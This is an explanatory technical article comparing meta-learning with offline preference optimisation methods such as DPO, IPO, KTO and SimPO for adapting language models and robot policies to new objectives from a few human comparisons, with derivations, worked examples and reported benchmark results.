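# Meta-learning for fast adaptation to new objectives compared with offline preference optimisation

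## What the two approaches are and what data each needs

Meta-learning and offline preference optimisation are two ways to adapt a machine-learning model, such as one that writes text or controls a robot, to a new objective using a limited number of human comparisons. In each comparison, a person looks at two outputs and marks the better one. In offline preference optimisation, a developer trains the model on a fixed set of comparisons made for the new objective. In meta-learning, the developer first uses comparisons from many other objectives to simulate adapting to a new one, so that a few comparisons for the actual new objective should then be enough.

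Suppose a company runs a language model that summarises long forum posts. A new reader wants the outcome of the story first, dislikes quotations and stops reading after two sentences, but may never have put these preferences into words. The reader is willing to compare fifty pairs of summaries, perhaps a hundred. The company also has comparisons from several hundred earlier readers, some of whom share the new reader's taste, though many do not. It can train on the new comparisons alone or find a way to use the earlier ones as well. The same choice arises when a robot arm is given a new goal. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) give the example of an arm that has to open a door when the earlier data cover windows and drawers. In this case, the person compares short clips of the arm moving.

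In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue against training either a separate model for each person or a single model for everybody. A separate model will overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of the few pairs it has, while a single model trains on conflicting tastes. How serious either problem is depends on how many pairs there are and how far the readers disagree.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

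The *policy* is the model that acts. Given an input $x$, such as a post to summarise, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$. For the robot, the input is the current state of the arm and its surroundings, and the output is the next movement. The *objective* is what the policy should achieve for one reader, language or task. Researchers usually write it as a *reward function* $r(x,y)$, which gives a higher number to outputs that serve the objective better. Nobody observes this function, but people can compare outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that in some domains people can do this more easily than give numerical scores.

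A *preference pair* consists of an input, two outputs and a label for the better output. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, but the label does not record whether the name, the caution or the length decided it. A handful of pairs is therefore consistent with many explanations. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats a set of $N$ labels as an $N$-bit description of a user, which can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user. Ten pairs can distinguish at most 1,024, and fewer if some of the labels are predictable from the others.

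To get from labels to rewards, almost all of this work relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each summary has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward summary a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. For robot clips, they add up the reward over each clip and compare the totals. Fitting a reward function means choosing the parameters that make the labels people gave most probable.

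Adding the same amount to the reward of every summary of a post doesn't change the formula's predictions, so the labels show only relative quality, not whether both summaries were poor. The formula also assumes that one reward function produced all the labels. Suppose half the earlier readers prefer the short summary with a reward difference of 2, and the other half prefer the long one just as strongly. The first group picks the short summary 88% of the time and the second group 12%, so the pooled labels split evenly and the fitted reward difference is zero, even though every reader has a preference about length.

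### Offline training

Offline training uses data already collected. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as training in which no more data is collected while the algorithm learns. The related terms "off-policy" and "batch" are looser. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that off-policy methods can learn from another policy's data but often collect more as they learn, and that batch learning sometimes means collecting data in successive rounds.

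*Offline preference optimisation* applies this restriction to preference pairs, so the set of pairs is complete before training starts and training collects no new outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits the policy to the pairs without a separate reward model, and penalises departure from a *reference policy*, the model that training starts from. In the paper's standard pipeline, the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the reference policy, asks people to label them, and then trains.

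The alternative is to keep collecting labels during training. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, the policy acts, people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward estimate is updated, all at the same time, so the labels stay relevant as the policy changes. An offline method gets no new labels, so it depends on *coverage*, which is how well the fixed data represent the outputs that a good policy would produce. If none of the fifty pairs contains a two-sentence summary, the new reader's labels can suggest a preference for brevity, but they cannot show what a good two-sentence summary looks like.

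### Meta-training and adaptation

The *target objective* is the new one, here the new reader's taste. The *source objectives* are those for which data already exist, here the tastes of earlier readers. *Meta-training* is training on many source objectives so that later learning on a target, called *adaptation*, needs little data. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes the idea as treating entire tasks as training examples. Here, a meta-learner improves with each reader it trains on, as an ordinary learner does with each labelled pair.

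For this to work, each source reader's pairs have to play two parts. The developer divides them into a *support set*, which the model adapts to, and a *query set*, which scores the adapted model. Meta-training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw an earlier reader at random and pretend that this reader is new.
2. Adapt a copy of the model to the reader's support set.
3. Measure how well the adapted copy predicts or satisfies the labels in the query set.
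4. Change the starting model so that copies adapted in this way would score better.

Steps 1 to 3 copy the situation the real newcomer will create. The two sets must not overlap, because otherwise a model could score well by memorising the support labels, which would not help with the next post. Researchers often call step 2 the "inner loop" and step 4 the "outer loop".

Meta-learning methods adapt in different ways. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced by Finn and colleagues, takes one or a few gradient steps, which are small changes to the model's weights that reduce its error on the support set. Singh and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and put the user's labelled pairs into the prompt. Cai and colleagues adapt only a short list of weights that set how much each of several shared reward functions counts for a given user.

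### Where the two approaches overlap

"Offline" describes where the data come from and "meta-learning" describes what the training is for, so a method can be both, either or neither. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, treat each language as a task and use the DPO loss for the adaptation step inside MAML. Their method is both meta-learning and offline, because every preference pair comes from a fixed dataset. Hejna and Sadigh also use MAML, but on a reward model, and they keep asking the user for comparisons after the robot starts its new task, so their adaptation is online. DPO on a fixed set of one reader's pairs is offline but involves no meta-learning. DPO can also be online, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count online variants as one branch of the family.

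The two approaches may look like rivals because they developed separately. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning from comparisons to preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced independently in 2011. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher reward.) Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a similar method for summaries of Reddit posts. DPO removed the reinforcement-learning stage in 2023. Meta-learning is older. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, date it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987. MAML appeared in 2017 and was tested on image classification, regression and reinforcement learning,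 but not on human preferences. Hejna and Sadigh combined meta-learning with preference learning for robots in 2022, and later work has done the same for language models.

The contrast that matters in practice is between fitting to the target's pairs alone and fitting that also draws on other objectives. Write $L(\theta; D)$ for the preference loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on pairs $D$, and $A(\theta, D)$ for the weights that result from adapting $\theta$ to $D$. *Target-only* fitting starts from the reference policy and computes $A(\theta_{\text{ref}}, D_{\text{target}})$. The other two routes look for a better place to start:

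$$\theta_{\text{multitask}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta; D_i), \qquad \theta_{\text{meta}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(A(\theta, S_i); Q_i\big).$$

Here $D_i$ is the set of all pairs for source objective $i$, and $S_i$ and $Q_i$ are its support and query sets. Both routes then adapt to the target pairs as before. The *multitask baseline* minimises the model's average loss before adaptation, whereas meta-training minimises its loss after adaptation. If half the readers prefer short summaries and half prefer detailed ones, both starting models may well write summaries of medium length. The meta-trained model should be easier to adapt to either preference, because its training optimised for adaptation.

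Lin and colleagues build their multitask baseline by keeping the source data and setting the inner loop's step size to zero. Adaptation during training then leaves the weights unchanged, and the second formula reduces to the first. This baseline is needed because a meta-learner differs from a target-only model in two ways: it is trained on more data, and it is trained to adapt. If it beats the target-only model, either difference could be the reason. Only the comparison with a multitask model isolates the effect of training to adapt. The name "multitask" can mislead because, as Hospedales and colleagues note, conventional multitask learning aims to solve a fixed set of known tasks, whereas the baseline here has to serve a reader who was not in the training data. In that role it amounts to ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning.

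### What each route consumes

| | Target-only | Multitask baseline | Meta-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target pairs | The only preference data | A few, for adaptation | A few, for adaptation |
| Source pairs | None | Many, pooled | Many, sorted by objective and split into support and query sets |
| Unlabelled behaviour | For the reference policy and as material for pairs | The same, for sources as well | The same, for sources as well |
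| Computation before the target is known | Training the reference policy | One further ordinary training run | A further run with an adaptation inside every step |
| Computation afterwards | A full fit for each target | A fit from a better start | A few steps, or only a longer prompt |

Target pairs are the scarce data because labelling them takes the new user's time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of a second or two each, so a hundred comparisons would take five to eight minutes. Two summaries of a long post take longer to read. Lin and colleagues used target budgets ranging from 100 to 40,000 pairs. No individual reader will ever supply 40,000 pairs, although a language community might.

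Source pairs cost less per pair, but they need a record of whose objective each one expresses. Singh and colleagues call this a weak requirement because an identifier for each labeller is enough, without any description of the person. If the identifiers have been removed, the dataset can still be used for pooled training but can no longer be split by labeller. When developers lack real source pairs, they make them. Singh and colleagues used publicly available language models to generate more than a million preferences for invented users. Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten earlier robot tasks whose reward functions they knew, and labelled each pair of clips by which had the higher total reward. If only the old policies are available, they suggest treating behaviour from task $i$'s own policy as better, for task $i$, than behaviour from any other policy.

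Unlabelled behaviour means outputs that nobody has compared, such as stored summaries or logs of a robot arm moving. It trains the reference policy and supplies the candidates that people compare. For robotics, Kaufmann and colleagues also describe methods that draw clips from an existing log, collect labels on them, fit a reward model and then train the policy offline. A reward model fitted to a few labels can therefore score a much larger set of recorded movements.

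Meta-learning moves computation from after a new objective arrives to before it. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that must learn the layout of each kitchen it enters. Meta-training across many kitchens takes more data overall than pre-training in one kitchen and fine-tuning in the customer's, but the developer does it only once, and the robot then needs less data in each new kitchen. If the source data and extra training cost $C$, and each new objective then costs $s$ less to serve, the developer recovers the cost after $C/s$ objectives. A developer who expects a summariser to have thousands of readers can justify a large $C$, but a laboratory that needs one robot arm to do one job probably cannot, unless the source data already exist.

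Beck and colleagues name a second drawback, which remains even when the source data are free. Meta-training fits the learning procedure to the source objectives, so the procedure may work less well on objectives unlike them. If earlier readers differed only in how long they liked their summaries, the model has been trained to adjust length, which may be of little help to a new reader who wants the outcome first.

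## Fitting a policy offline to one objective's preferences

Target-only fitting of a language model uses DPO, which raises the probability of each preferred summary relative to the rejected one. For a robot, the standard procedure is to fit a reward function to the labelled clips and then train the policy on a larger log of recorded movement.

### From a reward objective to the DPO loss

DPO has the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

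$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

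RLHF estimates $r$ from the labels and then searches for $\pi$ by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the search because the problem has an exact solution. For any prompt, the objective equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each output's probability scaled according to its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds between two summaries by $e^3$, or about 20.

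Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for text, because it is a sum over every possible summary. Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Two summaries of the same post share the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

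$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big], \qquad h_\theta = \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. The *log-ratio* $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more or less likely an output has become since training began. The product $\beta h_\theta$ is the *margin*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution does not restrict the rewards DPO can represent, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt, which comparisons could not reveal.

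In practice, a developer takes four steps:

1. Choose the reference policy, ideally the model that wrote the outputs in the pairs. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to imitate the preferred outputs.
2. Compute the probability of both outputs in each pair under the reference policy.
3. Adjust the trainable policy to lower the loss, keeping the reference fixed.
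4. Stop after a few passes over the pairs.

### The gradient, and one pair worked through

The gradient of the loss shows what each pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ is the probability of the wrong label under the policy's implied reward, so misranked pairs count for more. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the language model could degenerate.

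Take one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose training has made the preferred summary about 7.4 times as likely as before, a log-ratio of +2, and has cut the rejected summary to 37% of its earlier probability, a log-ratio of −1. Then

$$h = 2 - (-1) = 3, \qquad \beta h = 0.3, \qquad \sigma(0.3) = 0.574, \qquad -\log 0.574 = 0.554.$$

Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the modelled preference was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. The odds between the two summaries have since changed by a factor of 20, but the modelled preference has risen by only seven percentage points. The weighting factor is now 0.426, so the pair keeps 85% of its initial influence. $h$ would have to grow to about 29 for the modelled preference to reach 95%. With a small $\beta$, a few dozen pairs can therefore change a model substantially before the loss levels off.

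### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

If the new reader labels each pair once, each preferred summary has won every comparison it appeared in. The Bradley–Terry model gives a win probability of 1 only when the reward difference is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, minimising the DPO loss on such data drives $h$ to infinity for any $\beta$.

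Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives $h$ a finite target instead:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5. The worked pair, at $h = 3$, is still below the target, and if $h$ rose to 7 the loss would bring it back down. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the motive for this loss was that removing the separate reward model also removes a source of regularisation, so DPO can end up with a policy that gives nearly the same output every time. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

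*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach IPO's finite target and still favour the rejected summary. Suppose the reference policy is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely to write the rejected summary as the preferred one. With a target of 5, a policy with zero IPO loss is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected summary.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) changes the data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace pairs with single outputs that a person marks as desirable or undesirable, because such marks are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. A reader who taps "thumbs down" on one summary has supplied a KTO example. The loss, as *SLIME* (2026) writes it, is

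$$\lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big) \;\text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0)) \;\text{ if undesirable},$$

where $\rho$ is the output's log-ratio and $z_0$ is a baseline, the policy's KL divergence from the reference. The form comes from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The separate weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ help when one kind of mark is rare.

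Ethayarajh and colleagues split $n$ pairs into $2n$ single examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. In another comparison, of four other methods including DPO, they found almost no gain over simply imitating good answers for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Imitating the preferred summaries is therefore a baseline worth running before trying any of these losses.

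SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, removes the reference policy. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives its loss as

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ turns a summary's log-probability into an average per token (a word or piece of a word), so a long summary does not score badly just for being long. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred output's score should exceed the rejected output's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that the main reason for the change is that DPO can rank a pair correctly by its log-ratios while the policy remains more likely to write the rejected output. SimPO instead trains the likelihood that the model uses when it writes. It also saves memory in standard implementations,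 although *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges that DPO can use as little memory if the developer runs the reference model separately.

The SimPO loss has no reference policy, so nothing in it keeps the model close to its starting point. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues that, because the loss requires the preferred output to lead by a margin, it keeps pushing strongly even after that output has become more likely than the rejected one, which drives probabilities towards their extremes whether or not the text is factually correct.

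### Fitting a robot policy from a recorded log

A robot's movement now determines which states it will face later, so a good policy needs to know where each movement leads as well as which clips a person likes. A log of past movement contains that information even if nobody has labelled it. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, use the log in four steps:

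1. Take short segments from the log and ask a person to compare them two at a time.
2. Fit a reward network to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Use the network to assign a reward to every step in the log, including steps that nobody compared.
4. Train a policy on the relabelled log by offline reinforcement learning.

In step 4, the algorithm typically learns a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each state. This lets it join parts of different recordings into behaviour that no single recording contains. In one experiment, the log showed a simulated robot travelling between random points in an open area. A person's comparisons were enough to train the robot to circle the area anticlockwise, which it had never done in the log.

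Other methods learn a policy from the labels without a separate reward model. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) is the closest to DPO. It treats the log-probability of an action as a measure of how good the action is and trains the policy so that preferred segments have the higher total. Inverse preference learning (IPL) learns a value for each action, computes the reward that those values imply, and fits that reward to the labels. Direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO) trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments than the rejected ones. Offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO) trains one policy that takes a short vector as an extra input, and uses the preferences to find the best vector.

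These methods avoid one source of error because they have no reward network for the policy to exploit. Two-stage methods can more easily use the unlabelled part of the log and any existing offline algorithm. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Averaging the normalised scores over the tasks gives 57 for CPL and 56 for IPL, against 31 for Preference Transformer, an earlier two-stage method. OPRIDE's own two-stage method averages 67. Skipping the reward model therefore gave no advantage over a two-stage method that chose its comparisons well and guarded against errors in the reward.

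### Choosing which segments to compare

The choice of questions matters when a person will answer only ten. Shin and colleagues trained several reward networks from different random starting points and asked about pairs on which the networks' predictions differed. They measured disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of networks that score one segment higher, so it is largest when the networks split evenly. Choosing pairs this way worked better than choosing them at random on four of five tasks. In a small maze, 15 comparisons brought the policy close to one trained on the true reward for a million recorded steps. A larger maze required more than 15, and for a simulated running robot they started with 50 pairs and added ten in each round.

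Disagreement about rewards can waste questions. Yang and colleagues give the example of two actions that both end an episode in a poor state. Their rewards may be very uncertain, but a good policy would choose neither, so comparing them is no help. OPRIDE instead looks for disagreement about which behaviour is better in the long run. It trains two value functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and selects the segments $a$ and $b$ that maximise

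$$\big|\big(V_1(a) - V_2(a)\big) - \big(V_1(b) - V_2(b)\big)\big|.$$

Suppose $V_1$ gives segments $a$ and $b$ values of 8 and 3, while $V_2$ gives them 4 and 6. The score is $|4 - (-3)| = 7$. $V_1$ ranks $a$ higher and $V_2$ ranks $b$ higher, so either answer will contradict one of them. After each answer, OPRIDE retrains its networks and chooses another pair. The labels arrive one by one, but the robot never moves during training, so the behaviour data stay fixed.

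The choice of questions made the largest difference on hard tasks. With the rest of the method unchanged, random questions led to scores of 14 on peg insertion and 29 on sweeping, while OPRIDE's questions led to 79 on both. On button pressing, the two scores were within a point of each other.

Yang and colleagues report that about ten queries are usually enough for reasonable performance. The condition is that the unlabelled dataset is much larger than the number of queries and covers useful behaviour. Leaving out logarithms and constants, their bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one has the form

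$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the log, $K$ is the number of labels, $d$ measures how complex the possible rewards are, and $C$ grows as the log covers good behaviour less well. More labels reduce only the term with $K$. If the log contains nothing like the desired movement, the developer needs other recordings, not more answers.

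The Meta-World logs were built to meet this condition. Each held 1,000 trajectories, 50 from a noisy version of a scripted controller for the same task and 950 from a variant that acted at random 80% of the time. Even so, some scores were still low with ten queries, such as 18 for pushing an object backwards and 14 for an assembly task. The hammering score rose from 50 with ten queries to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, then barely changed with up to 100 queries.

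Some scores also depend little on the labels. Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward with zero or a constant in 17 common offline tasks, and performance fell by at least a quarter in only five of them. When the log contains mostly good behaviour, an offline algorithm can succeed by imitating it. On Meta-World's push task, training with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, while OPRIDE with ten labels scored 59.1 in one experiment and 50.9 in another, so the labels added little or nothing. On the sweeping task, the labels raised the score from 29 to 79. The OPRIDE paper's evidence from human labels comes from five Atari games, where 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game, far more than the ten labels used here.

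A large log can also reduce how much must be learned from the labels. For example, FB-PbRL learns shared reward features and fits only their weights to a person's comparisons.

### How offline fits fail

With fifty pairs, a policy can memorise the labels. When it does, the training loss keeps falling while accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving or gets worse. That change in accuracy is hard to detect with so little data. If the developer holds back ten pairs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so a score of seven out of ten is compatible with guessing.

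The DPO loss can also fall while the preferred summaries become less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. In the worked pair, the log-ratios were +2 and −1. If they were −4 and −7, the difference would still be 3 and the loss would still be 0.554, but the preferred summary would be 55 times less likely than before training. In the simplified setting of *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, a policy can reach the minimum loss while almost never producing the preferred outputs, as long as it gives the rejected ones zero probability. Plotting the two log-ratios separately reveals this problem, which isn't visible in the loss curve.

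Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* that DPO is known to shift probability from outputs in the dataset to outputs outside it, which is why developers usually run only a few passes over the data. Another remedy is to add a term that rewards imitating the preferred outputs, as the DPO variants CPO and ORPO do.

Poor coverage may not show up in the loss or in held-out accuracy, since the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that strong optimisation can move a policy into regions where the feedback provides little information about quality. To check for this, the developer has to generate summaries with the trained policy and ask the reader to compare them with the reference policy's.

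The two-stage methods can also fail through reward over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward network, so its predicted reward rises while its real performance stalls or falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) distinguishes this from over-optimisation in DPO, which has no separate reward model and instead overfits to the preference pairs. To limit over-optimisation, OPRIDE relies less on distant rewards where its value estimates disagree most. For the most uncertain 30% of steps, it lowers the discount factor, the weight on each later step relative to the one before, from 0.99 to 0.7, which shortens the effective planning horizon from about 100 steps to about three. With random queries, this change improved on Preference Transformer in six of seven tasks.

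Even with plentiful labels, DPO and IPO can make a policy worse on prompts it already handled well. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, consider a reference policy that is optimal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions about the labelled outputs, that if training with such a loss improves the policy on the poor prompts, it must make the policy worse on the optimal ones. Both losses depend on the policy only through $h$, which is zero when the policy equals the reference, and for almost any set of labels, moving $h$ away from zero lowers the loss. Testing the policy only on the posts that the reader complained about would miss the damage to the others.

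### When newly sampled outputs beat fixed data

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that the quality of the pairs and the reference policy limits what offline training can achieve. Online methods sample new outputs from the policy as it changes and label them. Yang, Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025). The offline data were 64,000 preference annotations from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the outputs of other models. A reward model fitted to the same dataset labelled the new outputs.

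| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, offline DPO | 18.2% | 25.2% | 28.9% | 6.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, offline SimPO | 37.3% | 38.2% | 37.8% | 7.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, online DPO | 43.8% | 40.0% | 38.0% | 7.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaAPO | 47.5% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 7.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, offline DPO | 37.2% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 7.83 |
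| Qwen2.5-7B, offline SimPO | 40.0% | 40.8% | 54.6% | 7.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, online DPO | 48.3% | 46.6% | 53.7% | 7.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MetaAPO | 49.1% | 47.7% | 58.4% | 7.78 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 26 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. Much of Llama's gap came from the choice of loss, since offline SimPO came within two points of online DPO after adjusting for length and beat it on MT-Bench. For Qwen, offline DPO had the best MT-Bench score of any method. New outputs therefore helped on most measures, but the benefit depended on the test and on how good the offline method was.

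The online methods used no new human labels in this experiment. Their reward model was trained on the offline dataset, so the gain came from applying existing judgements to outputs that the current policy generates. This resembles the relabelling step for robots. The reward model was fitted to tens of thousands of annotations, and one fitted to a single reader's fifty pairs would be much less reliable. That reader would probably have to judge the new summaries themselves, and each judgement would count against the same small labelling budget. For a robot, trying out new behaviour can also be slow or dangerous.

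Yang, Xu and colleagues propose MetaAPO, a method for choosing which offline preference pairs to supplement with new responses. A small network takes the policy's current DPO score on an offline pair and returns a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1-w$, the policy generates eight new responses to the same prompt, and the reward model ranks them. Training then gives weight $w$ to the offline pair and $1-w$ to the new pair. Every eight steps, an update to the network lowers $w$ where new pairs have scored better than offline ones and raises it where they have scored worse.

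MetaAPO needed new annotations for 58% of the prompts and reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 47.5%. Generating new responses for every prompt gave a slightly lower win rate of 46.1%. Choosing half the prompts at random gave 42.6%, and replacing the learned loss weights with equal ones gave 39.3%. Most of the value of online data thus came from prompts where the fixed pairs no longer suited the policy, and from giving the new pairs more weight on those prompts.

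### Comparing the losses, and searching for better ones

With language models, it is hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the loss or from noise, model size or the judge's preferences. Alfano and colleagues therefore tested eight algorithms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where they knew the true reward. They started with a policy that could already make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk, and gave it the new objective of walking without using one leg. The original policy scored about 1,700 on this objective, and a policy trained directly on the true reward scored 3,900.

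Each dataset contained 1,280 pairs of trajectories. In the base version, every pair had one trajectory from the original policy and one from the directly trained policy. The mixed-quality version drew each trajectory from either policy at random, so in about half the pairs both trajectories came from the same policy. The noisy versions flipped 10% or 30% of the labels. Alfano and colleagues tuned each algorithm for each dataset and averaged the results of 25 training runs.

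| Method | Base | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred trajectories | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,000 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 1,953 |
| RRHF | 2,789 | 2,245 | 1,730 | 330 |
| SLiC-HF | 3,255 | 2,478 | 2,329 | 1,135 |
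| R-DPO | 2,606 | 2,107 | 2,099 | 1,667 |
| Loss discovered on 30% flipped labels | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

None of the eight algorithms reached a score of 3,900. SimPO was the best on the base and mixed-quality data but by far the worst when 30% of the labels were wrong. At that noise level, no algorithm beat plain imitation, and DPO and IPO scored below the untrained starting policy, which scored 1,700. The scores of CPO and ORPO, which include an imitation term, fell less. If a reader labels carelessly or changes their mind, including an imitation term may therefore matter more than choosing between DPO and IPO.

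The last row of the table comes from an automated search. Alfano and colleagues defined a family of losses that includes DPO and ORPO, with small neural networks in place of fixed functions such as the logarithm. An evolutionary algorithm then repeated a cycle:

1. Make 256 slightly different versions of the current loss.
2. Train a separate policy with each version on the same preference dataset.
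3. Run each policy in the simulator 100 times and record its average true reward.
4. Change the loss in the direction that the better versions indicate.

Unlike DPO and SimPO, the discovered losses kept making large changes to the policy after the preferred trajectory had become more likely than the rejected one. This was their main difference from the hand-designed losses. It helped with the ant, but the same losses did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suggest that the ant datasets covered the possible behaviour well, whereas language data are sparse, so fitting them this aggressively hurts performance.

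They had more success with a hand-designed loss based on the same finding. It begins with imitation and gradually shifts to SimPO. On three combinations of language model and dataset, the best version beat DPO's raw win rate by 1.5 to 8.8 points. After adjustment for response length, it was about one point ahead on two combinations and two points behind on the third.

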